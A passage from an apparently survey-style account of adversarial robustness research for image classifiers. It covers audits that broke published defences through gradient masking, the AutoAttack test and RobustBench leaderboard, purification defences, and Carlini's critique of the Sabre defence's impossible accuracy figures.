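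Xie and colleagues had proposed a defence that resizes each picture to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels across and then pads it at random to 331. That gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. They attacked a small, fixed set of these combinations, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed an attack over a larger set as "computationally impossible". EOT does not need the full set, because it draws a fresh sample at each step. It reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model got the picture wrong ten times out of ten.

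The original test of stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off parts of the network at random, had a similar flaw. It used a single step along a gradient from a single run. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients from ten runs at each of many steps and also repaired a division by numbers close to zero, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

Attacking the defences with very long computations required few new techniques. PixelDefend uses a model of what ordinary pictures look like to purify each input before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper set aside an attack on the whole system because the gradient would vanish and the attack would need too much computation. But a purified picture is nearly the same as the original, so an attacker using BPDA can treat the purifier as a step that changes nothing when computing the gradient. If the purifier is $g$ and $g(x)\approx x$, the attacker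 takes the gradient of the classifier $f$ at the point $g(x)$. This reduced PixelDefend's accuracy under attack from 46% to 9%.

Defense-GAN, the one defence that was only partly broken, replaces each input with the closest picture that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator can produce adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version finds the closest picture only approximately, and part of its robustness came from this imprecision, which often spoiled the attack. They therefore attacked the real version separately, with BPDA, and left it at 55% accuracy.

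| Defence | Accuracy under its authors' attacks | Accuracy in the 2018 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Five image transformations | over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training | about 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

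The rows cover different data sets and limits, so they show how far each defence fell short of its claim but do not rank the defences. Guo and colleagues' image transformations included compressing the image and rebuilding it from patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues broke the transformations one at a time rather than in every combination, reasoning that a combination of weak defences is usually not much stronger than the best of them.

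The auditors also rebuilt some defences, since only four of the nine teams had released complete code. For PixelDefend they used a newer relative of the original purifier because a trained copy was available. A defender could object that the broken system was not quite the published one. The auditors published their versions and attacks, which made this objection easy to check, and they discussed the findings with members of five of the seven teams whose methods had failed. Some details remained in dispute. The image-transformation team, for instance, suggested that the patch method might do better against an attacker who did not know exactly how it worked, which is a different threat model from the white-box one in the audit.

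### Why adversarial training held

Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims that Mądry and colleagues made for adversarial training, or those that Na and colleagues made for a variant called cascade adversarial training. Adversarial training does not hide the gradient, so PGD still works properly on the trained model and succeeds on about half the images. Mądry's group had also run every check for obfuscated gradients that Athalye's group later listed.

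Na and colleagues' defence, the weaker of the two that survived, held up because they had claimed so little for it. They had attacked their own model with a strong method and reported 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015, where Mądry's model keeps over 70%. Researchers had found even adversarial training hard to apply to the larger ImageNet pictures, and it gave little protection against changes measured in a different way from the ones used in training.

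Mądry also commented on an early draft of the audit that confirmed his defence. That tie may make readers doubt the audit's independence, but other attackers, including Croce and Hein, had strong reasons to lower the figure and lowered it only slightly.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

Two years later Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Mądry chose thirteen peer-reviewed defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. If two defences rested on the same idea, or seemed likely to fail for the same reason, the auditors kept only one.

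Tramèr and colleagues reported that almost no defences were tested against an adaptive attack in their own papers in 2017, compared with a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Only three of the ten detectors audited in 2017 came with code, but the 2020 auditors got the code for all thirteen defences, either publicly or on request. They could attack the original programs, and often the original trained models, so the objection about rebuilt defences mostly no longer applied.

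In the 2020 audit, Tramèr and colleagues weakened all thirteen defences they tested. Carlini later explained that the defenders' own adaptive attacks were real but too weak. Unlike the 2018 audit, the 2020 audit needed almost no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the tools for a proper test already existed and that the defenders had used them badly.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng had designed one of the thirteen defences to make gradients useless. In an ordinary network, each layer passes on its positive values and replaces the negative ones with zero. In theirs, each layer keeps only its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. If $k$ is two, a layer that computes 4.0, 2.01, 2.00, 0.7 and 0.1 passes on 4.0, 2.01, 0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture swaps the second and third values, the layer passes on 4.0, 0, 2.01, 0 and 0. The next layer then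 receives a very different input, and many such switches add up to a jump in the final answer.

The loss therefore resembles a field of small plateaus at different heights. The gradient at any point gives the slope of that plateau but no information about the next one, which may be very close. When Tramèr and colleagues moved an image in a random direction, changes of less than 0.1% made the loss jump several times.

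Xiao and colleagues claimed the strongest results for the version in which each layer keeps a tenth of its values, with 13.1% accuracy under attack after normal training and 50.0% after adversarial training. They used attacks of 20 to 40 steps and did not repeat them from new starting points. They also tried adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if training starts from different random weights. Even the best attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time, so they can hardly refute a claim of 50% accuracy.

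The auditors first tried the obvious improvement, running PGD for 400 steps. This found adversarial examples, but seemingly by luck, since the loss went up and down without getting reliably worse for the defender. They then used 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step to estimate the average slope of the surrounding area, instead of relying on the gradient at a single point. Averaging largely cancels out the small jumps. A hundred such steps reduced the normally trained model's accuracy to 0% and the adversarially trained model's to 0.16%.

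This took two million shifted copies for every picture. That much computation slows the attack, but Athalye and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that merely slowing an attack, say from one second to ten, does not make a defence more robust.

An attack designed for this defence showed that almost none of the pictures were safe. Croce and Hein's ready-made random search had left a model of the same design with 20.44% accuracy, which on its own would have suggested that a fifth were safe. Tramèr and colleagues took such gaps as evidence that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

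The auditors also had a small stake in this result. Carlini had argued in 2018 that obfuscated gradients do not provide real robustness, and a defence that deliberately used them and withstood attack would have been a counterexample. The auditors say this when they explain why they chose the defence.

### Errors in the defenders' tests

Some of the other defences failed after very ordinary corrections to their evaluations. One, by Pang and colleagues, trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, so that a change that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy at a limit of 0.01. Changing only the settings of the PGD attack lowered this to 7%. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, using 50 steps instead of ten reduced it to 20%, using 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per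 picture reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, run several times on the remaining pictures, then reduced accuracy to zero.

Verma and Swami's defence also combined several networks, using a scheme borrowed from error-correcting codes. They reported nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, which is impossible because the attacker can then turn every picture grey. But Verma and Swami noted only that accuracy fell as the limit grew, and called this "crucial evidence" that their defence did not rely on gradient masking. The defence did mask gradients, because it included two mathematical operations that cancel out on paper but destroy the gradient when a computer rounds the numbers. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations and repeated the attack from several starting points, which cut accuracy at the usual limit from the claimed 57% to less than 5%.

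The most instructive case is a defence by Yin and colleagues, because its auditors, Tramèr and colleagues, thought at first that it would hold. A classifier proposes a class, and a separate detector for that class decides whether to accept the picture. Yin and colleagues kept the design simple, tested the detectors alone and together, and wrote a sensible adaptive attack. In that attack, they first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes. But only the detector for the proposed class has to accept the picture, so raising the other scores used up part of the small change to the picture that the attacker was allowed. The auditors instead targeted each wrong class in turn and kept the best result.

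| Defence | Accuracy in its authors' tests | Accuracy in the 2020 audit |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Disagreeing networks | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Class detectors behind a classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Class detectors alone | 55% | 37% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |

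ME-Net deletes many pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Mixup inference blends the input with other pictures and averages the answers. The remaining defences in the audit are harder to fit in the table because their papers use different measures of success. One protects speech recognition. The auditors typically had to distort the sound by 46 steps with the defence and 41 without it, on a scale of 65,536 steps.

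The lower rows show that a weakened defence is not always broken. Tramèr and colleagues said from the start that they wanted to find out whether the original test had been adequate, not to bring every figure to zero. For Yin's defence, they had some reason to believe that 11% and 37% were near the true values, since using twice as many steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. For Mixup inference, they expected more repetitions to lower the result further but stopped because of the computation required. They did not test one version of ME-Net because training it would have taken about ten years on a single processor.

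The auditors themselves report that all but one of the teams accepted the results, but their code is public, so any team could have contradicted them with evidence.

### What the two samples can show

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate ideas, so the failure of all thirteen does not establish a failure rate for published defences. Had the thirteen been a random sample, one could say with 95% confidence that at least 79% of all published defences would fail, because $0.79^{13}$ is about 0.05. But if the features that make a defence instructive are also signs of weakness, the same result would be quite likely even in a field where half the defences withstand attack.

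The auditors' reasons for choosing each defence suggest that some were likely to fail and others likely to hold. They picked k-Winners-Take-All because it did openly what the 2018 audit had called a flaw, and ME-Net because it resembled defences that Athalye and Carlini had already broken. But they expected one of Pang's defences to be a strong candidate, and they thought Yin's would withstand their attacks. They also state that they did not choose by result, and that the paper contains every defence they originally selected. If so, they did not leave out any defences that survived. Their selection could still favour weak defences, because they had read widely in the field and had a sense of which kinds break.

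The thirteen defences also overlap somewhat. Three come from Pang and his co-authors, and three combine several networks. The auditors had tried to avoid choosing defences that fail in similar ways, but noticed only afterwards that some did.

The 2018 audit supports a narrower conclusion more firmly. Because it covered all nine uncertified white-box defences at one conference, seven in nine is the true share that relied on obfuscated gradients there. It provides little evidence about rejected papers, other conferences or later years, and one of the seven methods was not called a defence in the paper that introduced it. Neither audit could avoid the bias towards publishing successful attacks.

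Carlini took part in all three audits, from 2017 to 2020, so they are not independent of one another. This matters more for the defences that withstood the audits than for those that failed, because anyone can check a failure. Other researchers independently reached the same result in two cases. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran published a very similar attack on one of the thirteen defences, and Ilyas and colleagues, who had developed nearly the same idea as Defense-GAN, found that it had the weakness the auditors described.

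The two audits cannot show whether careful adaptive testing by authors makes a defence more likely to survive. The share of defences tested this way rose from a third in the 2018 audit to nearly all in the 2020 audit, yet all thirteen defences in the later sample fell short. Ten of them had faced an adaptive attack from their authors and three had not. Since none survived, finding out whether the testing helped would require a different sample, in which some defences held. The 2020 audit does establish that a reader could no longer take the words "we evaluated against adaptive attacks" as a sign that a claim was sound.

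### What became of the ideas

By 2020 the auditors were using adversarial training as the standard for judging other defences. Many teams had added their own method to it and reported that the combination worked better than either one alone. Under stronger attacks, several of these combinations did worse than adversarial training alone. With only adversarial training, a network of the type used in the k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net papers keeps more than 40% accuracy under attack. Accuracy was 32% with ME-Net added and 0.16% with k-Winners-Take-All added.

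The explanation is that adversarial training relies on an attack to find the examples a model learns to resist. If the added defence weakens that attack, the model trains on weak examples and never learns to handle strong ones. The defender then tests the model with the same weakened attack and gets a high score. Thermometer encoding had failed in this way in 2018. Mądry worked on the 2020 audit and had an interest in the baseline used for comparison, but the comparison rests on published code.

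Ideas that had failed in one audit tended to come back in the next. The 2018 audit broke Guo's transformations, which included dropping pixels at random and restoring them, and ME-Net appeared the following year with a more elaborate version of much the same idea. ME-Net's own evaluation used BPDA, a lesson from the earlier break, but did not average over the randomness at each step. Adding EOT, which does this averaging, reduced accuracy under attack from 35% to 15% for the version without adversarial training.

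The attackers also misjudged some ideas. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner considered every detector they tested completely broken except one, which ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and checked whether the answers agreed. Fooling it on small colour photographs took changes five times as large as those needed without it, though still too small to see. They named randomness as the most promising direction for future work. A year later, an attack reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning, which also switches off random parts of the network, to 0%.

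Tramèr and colleagues did not dismiss the ideas behind the broken defences entirely, partly because of what they found with ME-Net. While looking for errors in their own attack, they removed the step that deletes and restores pixels and attacked the classifier alone. It had been trained only on damaged and repaired pictures, with no adversarial examples, yet they could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network's would have fallen to zero. Such training does make a model slightly more robust, as ME-Net claimed, but the paper's test put the effect at more than twice its actual size.

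## AutoAttack and RobustBench, a shared test and leaderboard

The auditors of 2018 and 2020 built a separate attack for almost every defence they tested, which few people can do. In 2020 Croce and Hein, both at the University of Tübingen, published AutoAttack, a program that any author can run instead. It applies the same four attacks, with the same settings, to every image classifier, so the author no longer chooses the loss function, the step size or the number of steps. In the 2020 audit, changing these choices was enough to reduce one team's reported accuracy under attack from 48.4% to 7%.

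Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that new defences should have to pass, not as the strongest possible attack.

### The four attacks

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps twice as large as the allowed limit to explore widely, then checks its progress at fixed points. In a 100-step run, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then more often. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best picture it has found.

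The two versions use different loss functions. One uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, whose gradient rounds to zero when a model is extremely confident. The other version uses the difference of logits ratio, which compares the model's raw class scores. If $z_y$ is the score of the true class and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ are the three highest scores, the loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

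Suppose the true class scores 8 and the next two score 5 and 3. The loss is −3/5, or −0.6. Multiplying every score by a thousand would make the model look far more confident, but the loss would still be −0.6. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class scores higher than the true one. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes, one at a time.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and succeeds if that change is within the limit. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that move the model's scores toward a wrong label.

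The table gives the accuracy that each attack left on five of the models Croce and Hein tested.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, score ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Authors' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
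| Atzmon and colleagues (handwritten digits) | 99.10% | 94.16% | 95.26% | 90.86% | 90.85% | 97.35% |
| Qin and colleagues | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% | 52.81% |

Testing Pang's network with only the cross-entropy version would have given a robust accuracy of nearly 90%, when the network's actual robust accuracy was zero. That version is still worth including because it did best against randomised defences. FAB was the best single attack on Wang and Zhang's network, and Square Attack was the best on the handwritten digits.

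AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. On Wang and Zhang's network, this gave an accuracy about two points lower than the best single attack did, because that attack missed some pictures that the others broke.

### The 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein tested 49 models with deterministic outputs, using the defenders' own trained models where they could get them and retraining the rest from the defenders' code. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Most of the others lost less than six points. The worst case was a handwritten-digit classifier by Taghanaki and colleagues, which fell from 64.25% to 0%.

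Qin's model was the only one whose measured robust accuracy did not fall under AutoAttack. Qin and colleagues had attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, far more computation than AutoAttack uses, and the two results differ by 0.03 points. Croce and Hein found that the most robust models all used some variant of adversarial training. Several defences reported to beat Mądry's original version of it turned out to be worse. Zhang and Xu, for instance, had reported 68.7% for their model, against 47.04% for Mądry's, but under AutoAttack theirs scored 36.45% and Mądry's 44.04%.

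They also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging twenty gradients at each step. Robust accuracy fell in all nine tests, and by more than ten percentage points in seven of them. A classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues dropped from 47.6% to 9.92%.

Croce and Hein had an interest in low figures, which made their attack look strong, but one of the defences they tested came from a paper Hein had co-written. The paper claimed 73.27% under a different limit, and AutoAttack lowered this to 72.91%. The sample depended on teams sharing their work, and several did not reply or could not supply a model or code. If teams with weak defences were less willing to share them, the re-test makes the field look better than it was.

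### RobustBench and its entry rules

RobustBench turned the one-off re-test into a permanent ranking. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on submitted models instead of relying on the teams' results. To enter, a team must have a public paper and share its trained model with the maintainers, but it need not release the model publicly. Until it shares the model, a team can submit its own AutoAttack result, which the maintainers mark as "unverified" and may later remove.

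The rules exclude three kinds of defence:

- Models whose gradient is zero over most inputs, such as thermometer encoding.
- Models that act at random, so that the same picture can get different labels.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each input before answering, such as Defense-GAN.

According to Croce and colleagues, the defences that RobustBench excludes usually only make gradient-based attacks harder, and no standard test works reliably on all of them. They restricted entries to keep the leaderboard's figures trustworthy, admitted that this could bias it, and promised to relax the rules if better tests appeared. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that it is weak.

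AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model satisfies the rules, as the maintainers discovered with Xiao's k-Winners-Take-All network. AutoAttack lowered the network's robust accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.50%, but running Square Attack, a black-box attack, from thirty starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. AutoAttack now warns of possible gradient masking when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved.

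The maintainers also invite outside attacks on the listed models. Each entry has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside attacks, but Croce and colleagues write that these were too infrequent to give a full picture of the field.

### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, a model from ICML 2024 ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. It was trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. Measured robust accuracy has risen considerably since the 2020 re-test, when the best model had 59.53%, and since 2021, when the leader had 66.56%.

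However, the leaderboard seems to have stopped growing. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took all 98 models from this ranking and dated them to between 2018 and 2024. As of late August 2025, the last change to RobustBench's code was on 31 March of that year, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The project was not archived and had only six open issues, so it looks more neglected than abandoned.

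The ranking also doesn't show how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered pictures compared with ordinary networks. Bunzel compared the models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.59 points less accurate. For about half of the comparisons on this and three other rankings, he had no published figure for the exact design and used a related one. With only exact matches, the average gap on this ranking was 7.92 points.

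AutoAttack is still in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, a 2026 defence paper, describes it as "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". When authors run AutoAttack themselves and the leaderboard no longer adds their models, they are again the only people who have tested the defence, though AutoAttack gives them much less freedom to choose a weak attack.

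### Defences that suit the test

Once everyone knows the test, researchers can fit a defence to it without meaning to. Suppose a researcher trains twenty equally robust versions of a model, and their AutoAttack scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the twenty will on average score almost a point above the mean of the others. Publishing that version can set a new record even though it is no more robust than the other nineteen.

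A defence can also have a feature that happens to hinder these four attacks. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to the layers of a trained model. The operation replaces an internal value with its average when the two are close. For example, if a value averages 2.0 and the cut-off is 0.3, 2.2 becomes 2.0 but 2.5 stays the same. The paper claims that adding this operation to the leading models on RobustBench set new records under AutoAttack.

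| Data set | Original model | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The figures in the last column come from APGD combined with BPDA, the technique from the 2018 audit for getting a gradient past a layer that blocks it. Under this attack, both models score slightly below the ones they were built on, as the leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes) now show. Part of the original gain was therefore probably gradient masking. AutoAttack gave no warning for either model. Its warning depends on Square Attack beating the gradient-based attacks, and here an attack that used a better gradient exposed the problem.

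### Purification defences

AutoAttack does worst on defences that clean the picture before classifying it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) introduced the best known of these, DiffPure. It adds random noise to the input, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes as well.

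A white-box attacker must compute the gradient through dozens of noise-removal steps, and storing all the intermediate results usually takes more memory than is available. Nie and colleagues used an approximation called the adjoint method, which needs less memory, and averaged over the randomness. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons AutoAttack fails on such defences: the gradient vanishes or explodes over the long computation, the attack needs too much memory, and the defence is too random.

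In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim re-tested the unchanged DiffPure defence. To fit the gradient computation into memory, they used a coarser version of the noise removal, with steps five times as large. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 74.38% with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with theirs. With steps 25 times as large, the approximation became too crude, and accuracy under the attack was 62.93%. They also found that PGD with averaging generally beat AutoAttack on these defences, by a wider margin as the defence added more noise.

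*ADBM* (2024) objects that Lee and Kim's attack still did not compute the full gradient, and that testing a random defence properly requires enough steps and random samples. *ADBM* proposes a rival purification method, so its authors benefit if DiffPure looks worse. Later work supports the criticism, though. According to the survey *Auto-ART*, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that purification collapses once the attacker computes the gradient correctly, even when the defence purifies a picture several times and takes a majority vote, and a second group independently confirmed this.

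New kinds of network, such as spiking networks, raise similar problems. Spiking networks lack a usable derivative because their units send all-or-nothing pulses. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* reports that evaluations using existing gradient-based attacks have greatly overestimated these networks' robustness.

Tailored attacks can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In 2024 Zhang and others reported breaking a defence that combines predictions made at several resolutions. The defence's author replied in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) that a coding error had let the attack change images by more than ten times the 8/255 limit, enough to be plainly visible. A shared program makes this kind of mistake less likely, because many people use the code and somebody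 will probably notice.

### Masking checklists as proof

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure for gradient masking. They reported that its accuracy was higher under Square Attack than under AutoAttack, and wrote that this "directly" showed insensitivity to masking. But Square Attack compares scores to decide which changes to keep, and random noise disturbs those comparisons too. Both attacks can therefore fail because of the noise, in which case the black-box attack doesn't reduce accuracy more than the white-box one.

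Researchers have often treated the absence of all five signs from the 2018 audit as evidence that a defence does not rely on masking, despite the auditors' own warning. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) cite eight papers that do this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns how much to add.

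Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on a hundred ImageNet classes. At a limit of 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy under PGD, and the standard version of the defence kept 60.60%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, the defended network kept only 44.50%. The defence had seemed to raise accuracy by almost ten points but actually lowered it by more than six. All five versions they tested at this limit showed the same reversal under PGD.

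However, Popovic and colleagues rely on the paper that introduced the defence as evidence that it passes the five checks, and that paper used other networks. A strict reader would want both results from the same model. The advice to average does not depend on this, since averaging takes little effort and a random defence is untested without it. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaging to the checklist and warn that the longer list will also miss some cases.

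### Is the standard setting realistic?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues make a different objection, which they first raised in 2021. They argue that changes of up to 8/255 are unrealistically strong because a simple program can detect them. Their detector breaks a picture, or the network's internal response to it, into spatial frequencies and looks for patterns that an attack leaves behind. They count an attack as successful only if it fools the classifier and escapes the detector.

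On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled an unprotected network every time, but a detector with access to the network's internals missed only 0.33% of the attack's images. The same type of detector missed 47% of the images from DeepFool and 40.67% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, two older methods that search for the smallest change that fools the network. Detection became easier on larger images. When the detector used only the images, it missed 11% of those AutoAttack produced from ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 pixels across, and 4.33% at 64 pixels.

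RobustBench defines robustness by whether any change within the limit alters the label, and AutoAttack is only a way of searching for such a change. It doesn't matter whether another program could detect the change, because the ranked models have no detector. If a defender adds one, it becomes part of the system, and the attacker may design an attack to evade it. None of the attacks in the experiment tried to evade the detector, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner had evaded all ten detectors they attacked.

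The objection is stronger as a warning about how people use the ranking. Lorenz and colleagues doubt that results on tiny images carry over to practical systems. Croce and colleagues largely agree, calling robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient and saying that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

### Testing the attacks

AutoAttack replaces the author's judgement with a program, so the program needs testing. AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues summarised in 2025, does this for gradient-based attacks, comparing 102 of them in more than 800 configurations. It counts every forward and backward pass through each network, so that no attack can gain an advantage from hidden restarts. Once an attack has used its allowed passes, AttackBench takes the best adversarial example found so far, whereas many libraries return the result of the last step.

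The benchmark then plots how the network's accuracy falls as the size limit grows. It draws the same curve for the best result any attack achieved at each size, and scores an attack by the area between the two curves. The final ranking averages the scores over all the networks, so an attack that works well on only one design ranks low.

APGD, which makes up half of AutoAttack, ranked among the four best attacks, and the testers had not written it. It was also among the more computationally demanding, especially on ImageNet. But the result holds only for good implementations. The original version did well, while the one in a popular library was the version that scored 26%. Other library attacks crashed or mixed up the class numbering.

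The score is relative to the 102 attacks in the comparison, so the best of them can score 100% even if they all miss the same weakness.

### Shared attacks and shared blind spots

AutoAttack and RobustBench clearly reduce dependence of interest, because the defence's author doesn't pick the attack and, for a verified entry, doesn't run it either. Their effect on dependence of method is less clear. Croce and Hein helped to write all four attacks, and they and their colleagues also wrote the entry rules and the warning. The rules admit only the kinds of model on which these attacks usually work, and the warning is based only on comparing the four attacks with one another. The maintainers also offer a collection of more than 80 models with RobustBench so that people can test an attack on many models, which should help somewhat. Researchers had often tested new attacks only on the same two well-known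 defences, and the maintainers suspected that some attacks were already overfitted to these.

AutoAttack probably overestimates the robustness of ordinary adversarially trained classifiers only slightly. Other attacks have barely changed the leading entries' scores. One lowered the 2021 leader's robust accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56%, and another lowered the top CIFAR-100 model's from 42.67% to 42.66%. Such agreement could also mean that the attacks are alike. For the certified classifier of handwritten digits, a proof shows that AutoAttack's figure is at most 0.64 points too high, but no comparable proof exists for the CIFAR-10 leaders.

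For other defences, relying on the shared test can let the weaknesses it misses go undetected. DiffPure and MeanSparse both did well under AutoAttack but lost their advantage against attacks written specifically for them. RobustBench can record such corrections, but it cannot ensure that anyone writes the attacks or reads the results. The April 2026 leaderboard listed MeanSparse in second place at 73.10%, but three months later Bunzel called it the most robust model and gave its accuracy as 75.28%.

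## Sabre, a defence broken four times through its public code

A leaderboard can only list attacks that somebody has written. Nicholas Carlini wrote four attacks in a few months against Sabre, a defence accepted for IEEE S&P 2024. Each of the first three changed a single line of Sabre's own code.

In *Sabre*, Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed filtering the frequencies in an input and then reconstructing it to give the classifier a cleaned version. They published their code, including the attack they had used for testing. Carlini (2024) started from this code in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, so he had full white-box access. He had no part in the defence but had an interest in the result. He had already broken more than 30 published defences and wanted to show that leading security conferences were still accepting bad ones.

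### Figures that no defence could reach

The first signs of trouble were in the Sabre paper's graphs. One shows accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as the limit on the attacker's changes grows. MNIST's pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and researchers usually set the limit at 0.3. The graph extends to 0.5, where Sabre's claimed accuracy is over 60% according to Carlini's blog post and 92.66% according to his paper, both of which are impossible.

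At a limit of 0.5 the attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey one. If the classifier labels that picture "3", it is right only about the threes, which gives 10% accuracy when the ten digits are equally common. Choosing labels at random doesn't help, because a defence that outputs "3" 40% of the time and "8" 60% of the time is right about 40% of the threes and 60% of the eights, which is again 10% overall. The most common digit in MNIST's test set is one, with 1,135 of the 10,000 pictures, so the exact ceiling is 11.35%.

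This holds for any classifier with any defence, and a reviewer can check it without knowing how Sabre works. If accuracy is still 60% after an attack at this limit, then in every hundred pictures the attack failed on at least 48 that would have been misclassified if replaced with a plain grey square. Shaham and colleagues, and later Verma and Swami, had published the same kind of claim, and Carlini says he had already explained the error in two papers.

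The other sign was that Sabre appeared to do better under attack. Diallo and Patras reported 83% accuracy on unaltered pictures in one experiment and 94% on attacked ones. But an attacker is always free to change nothing. In the notation used earlier for robust accuracy, the set $\Delta$ of allowed changes includes $\delta=0$, so for every picture

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\ \le\ \mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}.$$

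This means robust accuracy, averaged over the test set, can't exceed ordinary accuracy. Suppose the model gets 170 of 1,000 test pictures wrong before the attack, but only 60 wrong after it. The attack must have corrected at least 110 of the model's mistakes.

Diallo and Patras explained that Sabre raises accuracy by removing noise from its inputs. Carlini replied that an attack that returns the original picture would then be stronger than the one they had used, and that such an attack is obviously weak. Both statements can be true, because a filter built to remove noise may well work better on noisy pictures than on clean ones, and an attacker would then leave the picture clean. The explanation accounts for the 94%, but that figure still does not measure robustness.

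Carlini found even stranger figures in a paper from the previous year's IEEE S&P. The paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2.5, on the same scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 1 already lets the attacker replace any picture with any other, and higher limits add nothing, so attacks should succeed every time unless the classifier gives the same answer to everything. The paper also claimed that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of the pixels would fail. Almost every MNIST digit lies entirely within that area, so this attacker could erase a 7 and draw a 2.

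*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a 2024 critique of the field, points out that reviewers receive enormous numbers of submissions and cannot verify results by experiment. Sabre's reviewers, however, did not need experiments to check the figures above. Carlini says he feels bad about criticising volunteers, but concludes that the reviewers were either unable to do the work correctly or too overworked to do so.

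Reviewers can also be too suspicious of a defence. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes a rejected defence paper whose reviewers had told the authors to run an adaptive evaluation. The authors had already run one, so they asked how to design a better attack, and got no answer. An impossible number is a fairer reason to reject a paper than a general suspicion that some attack would work, because the authors can check the arithmetic and dispute it.

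### Two opposite errors with BPDA

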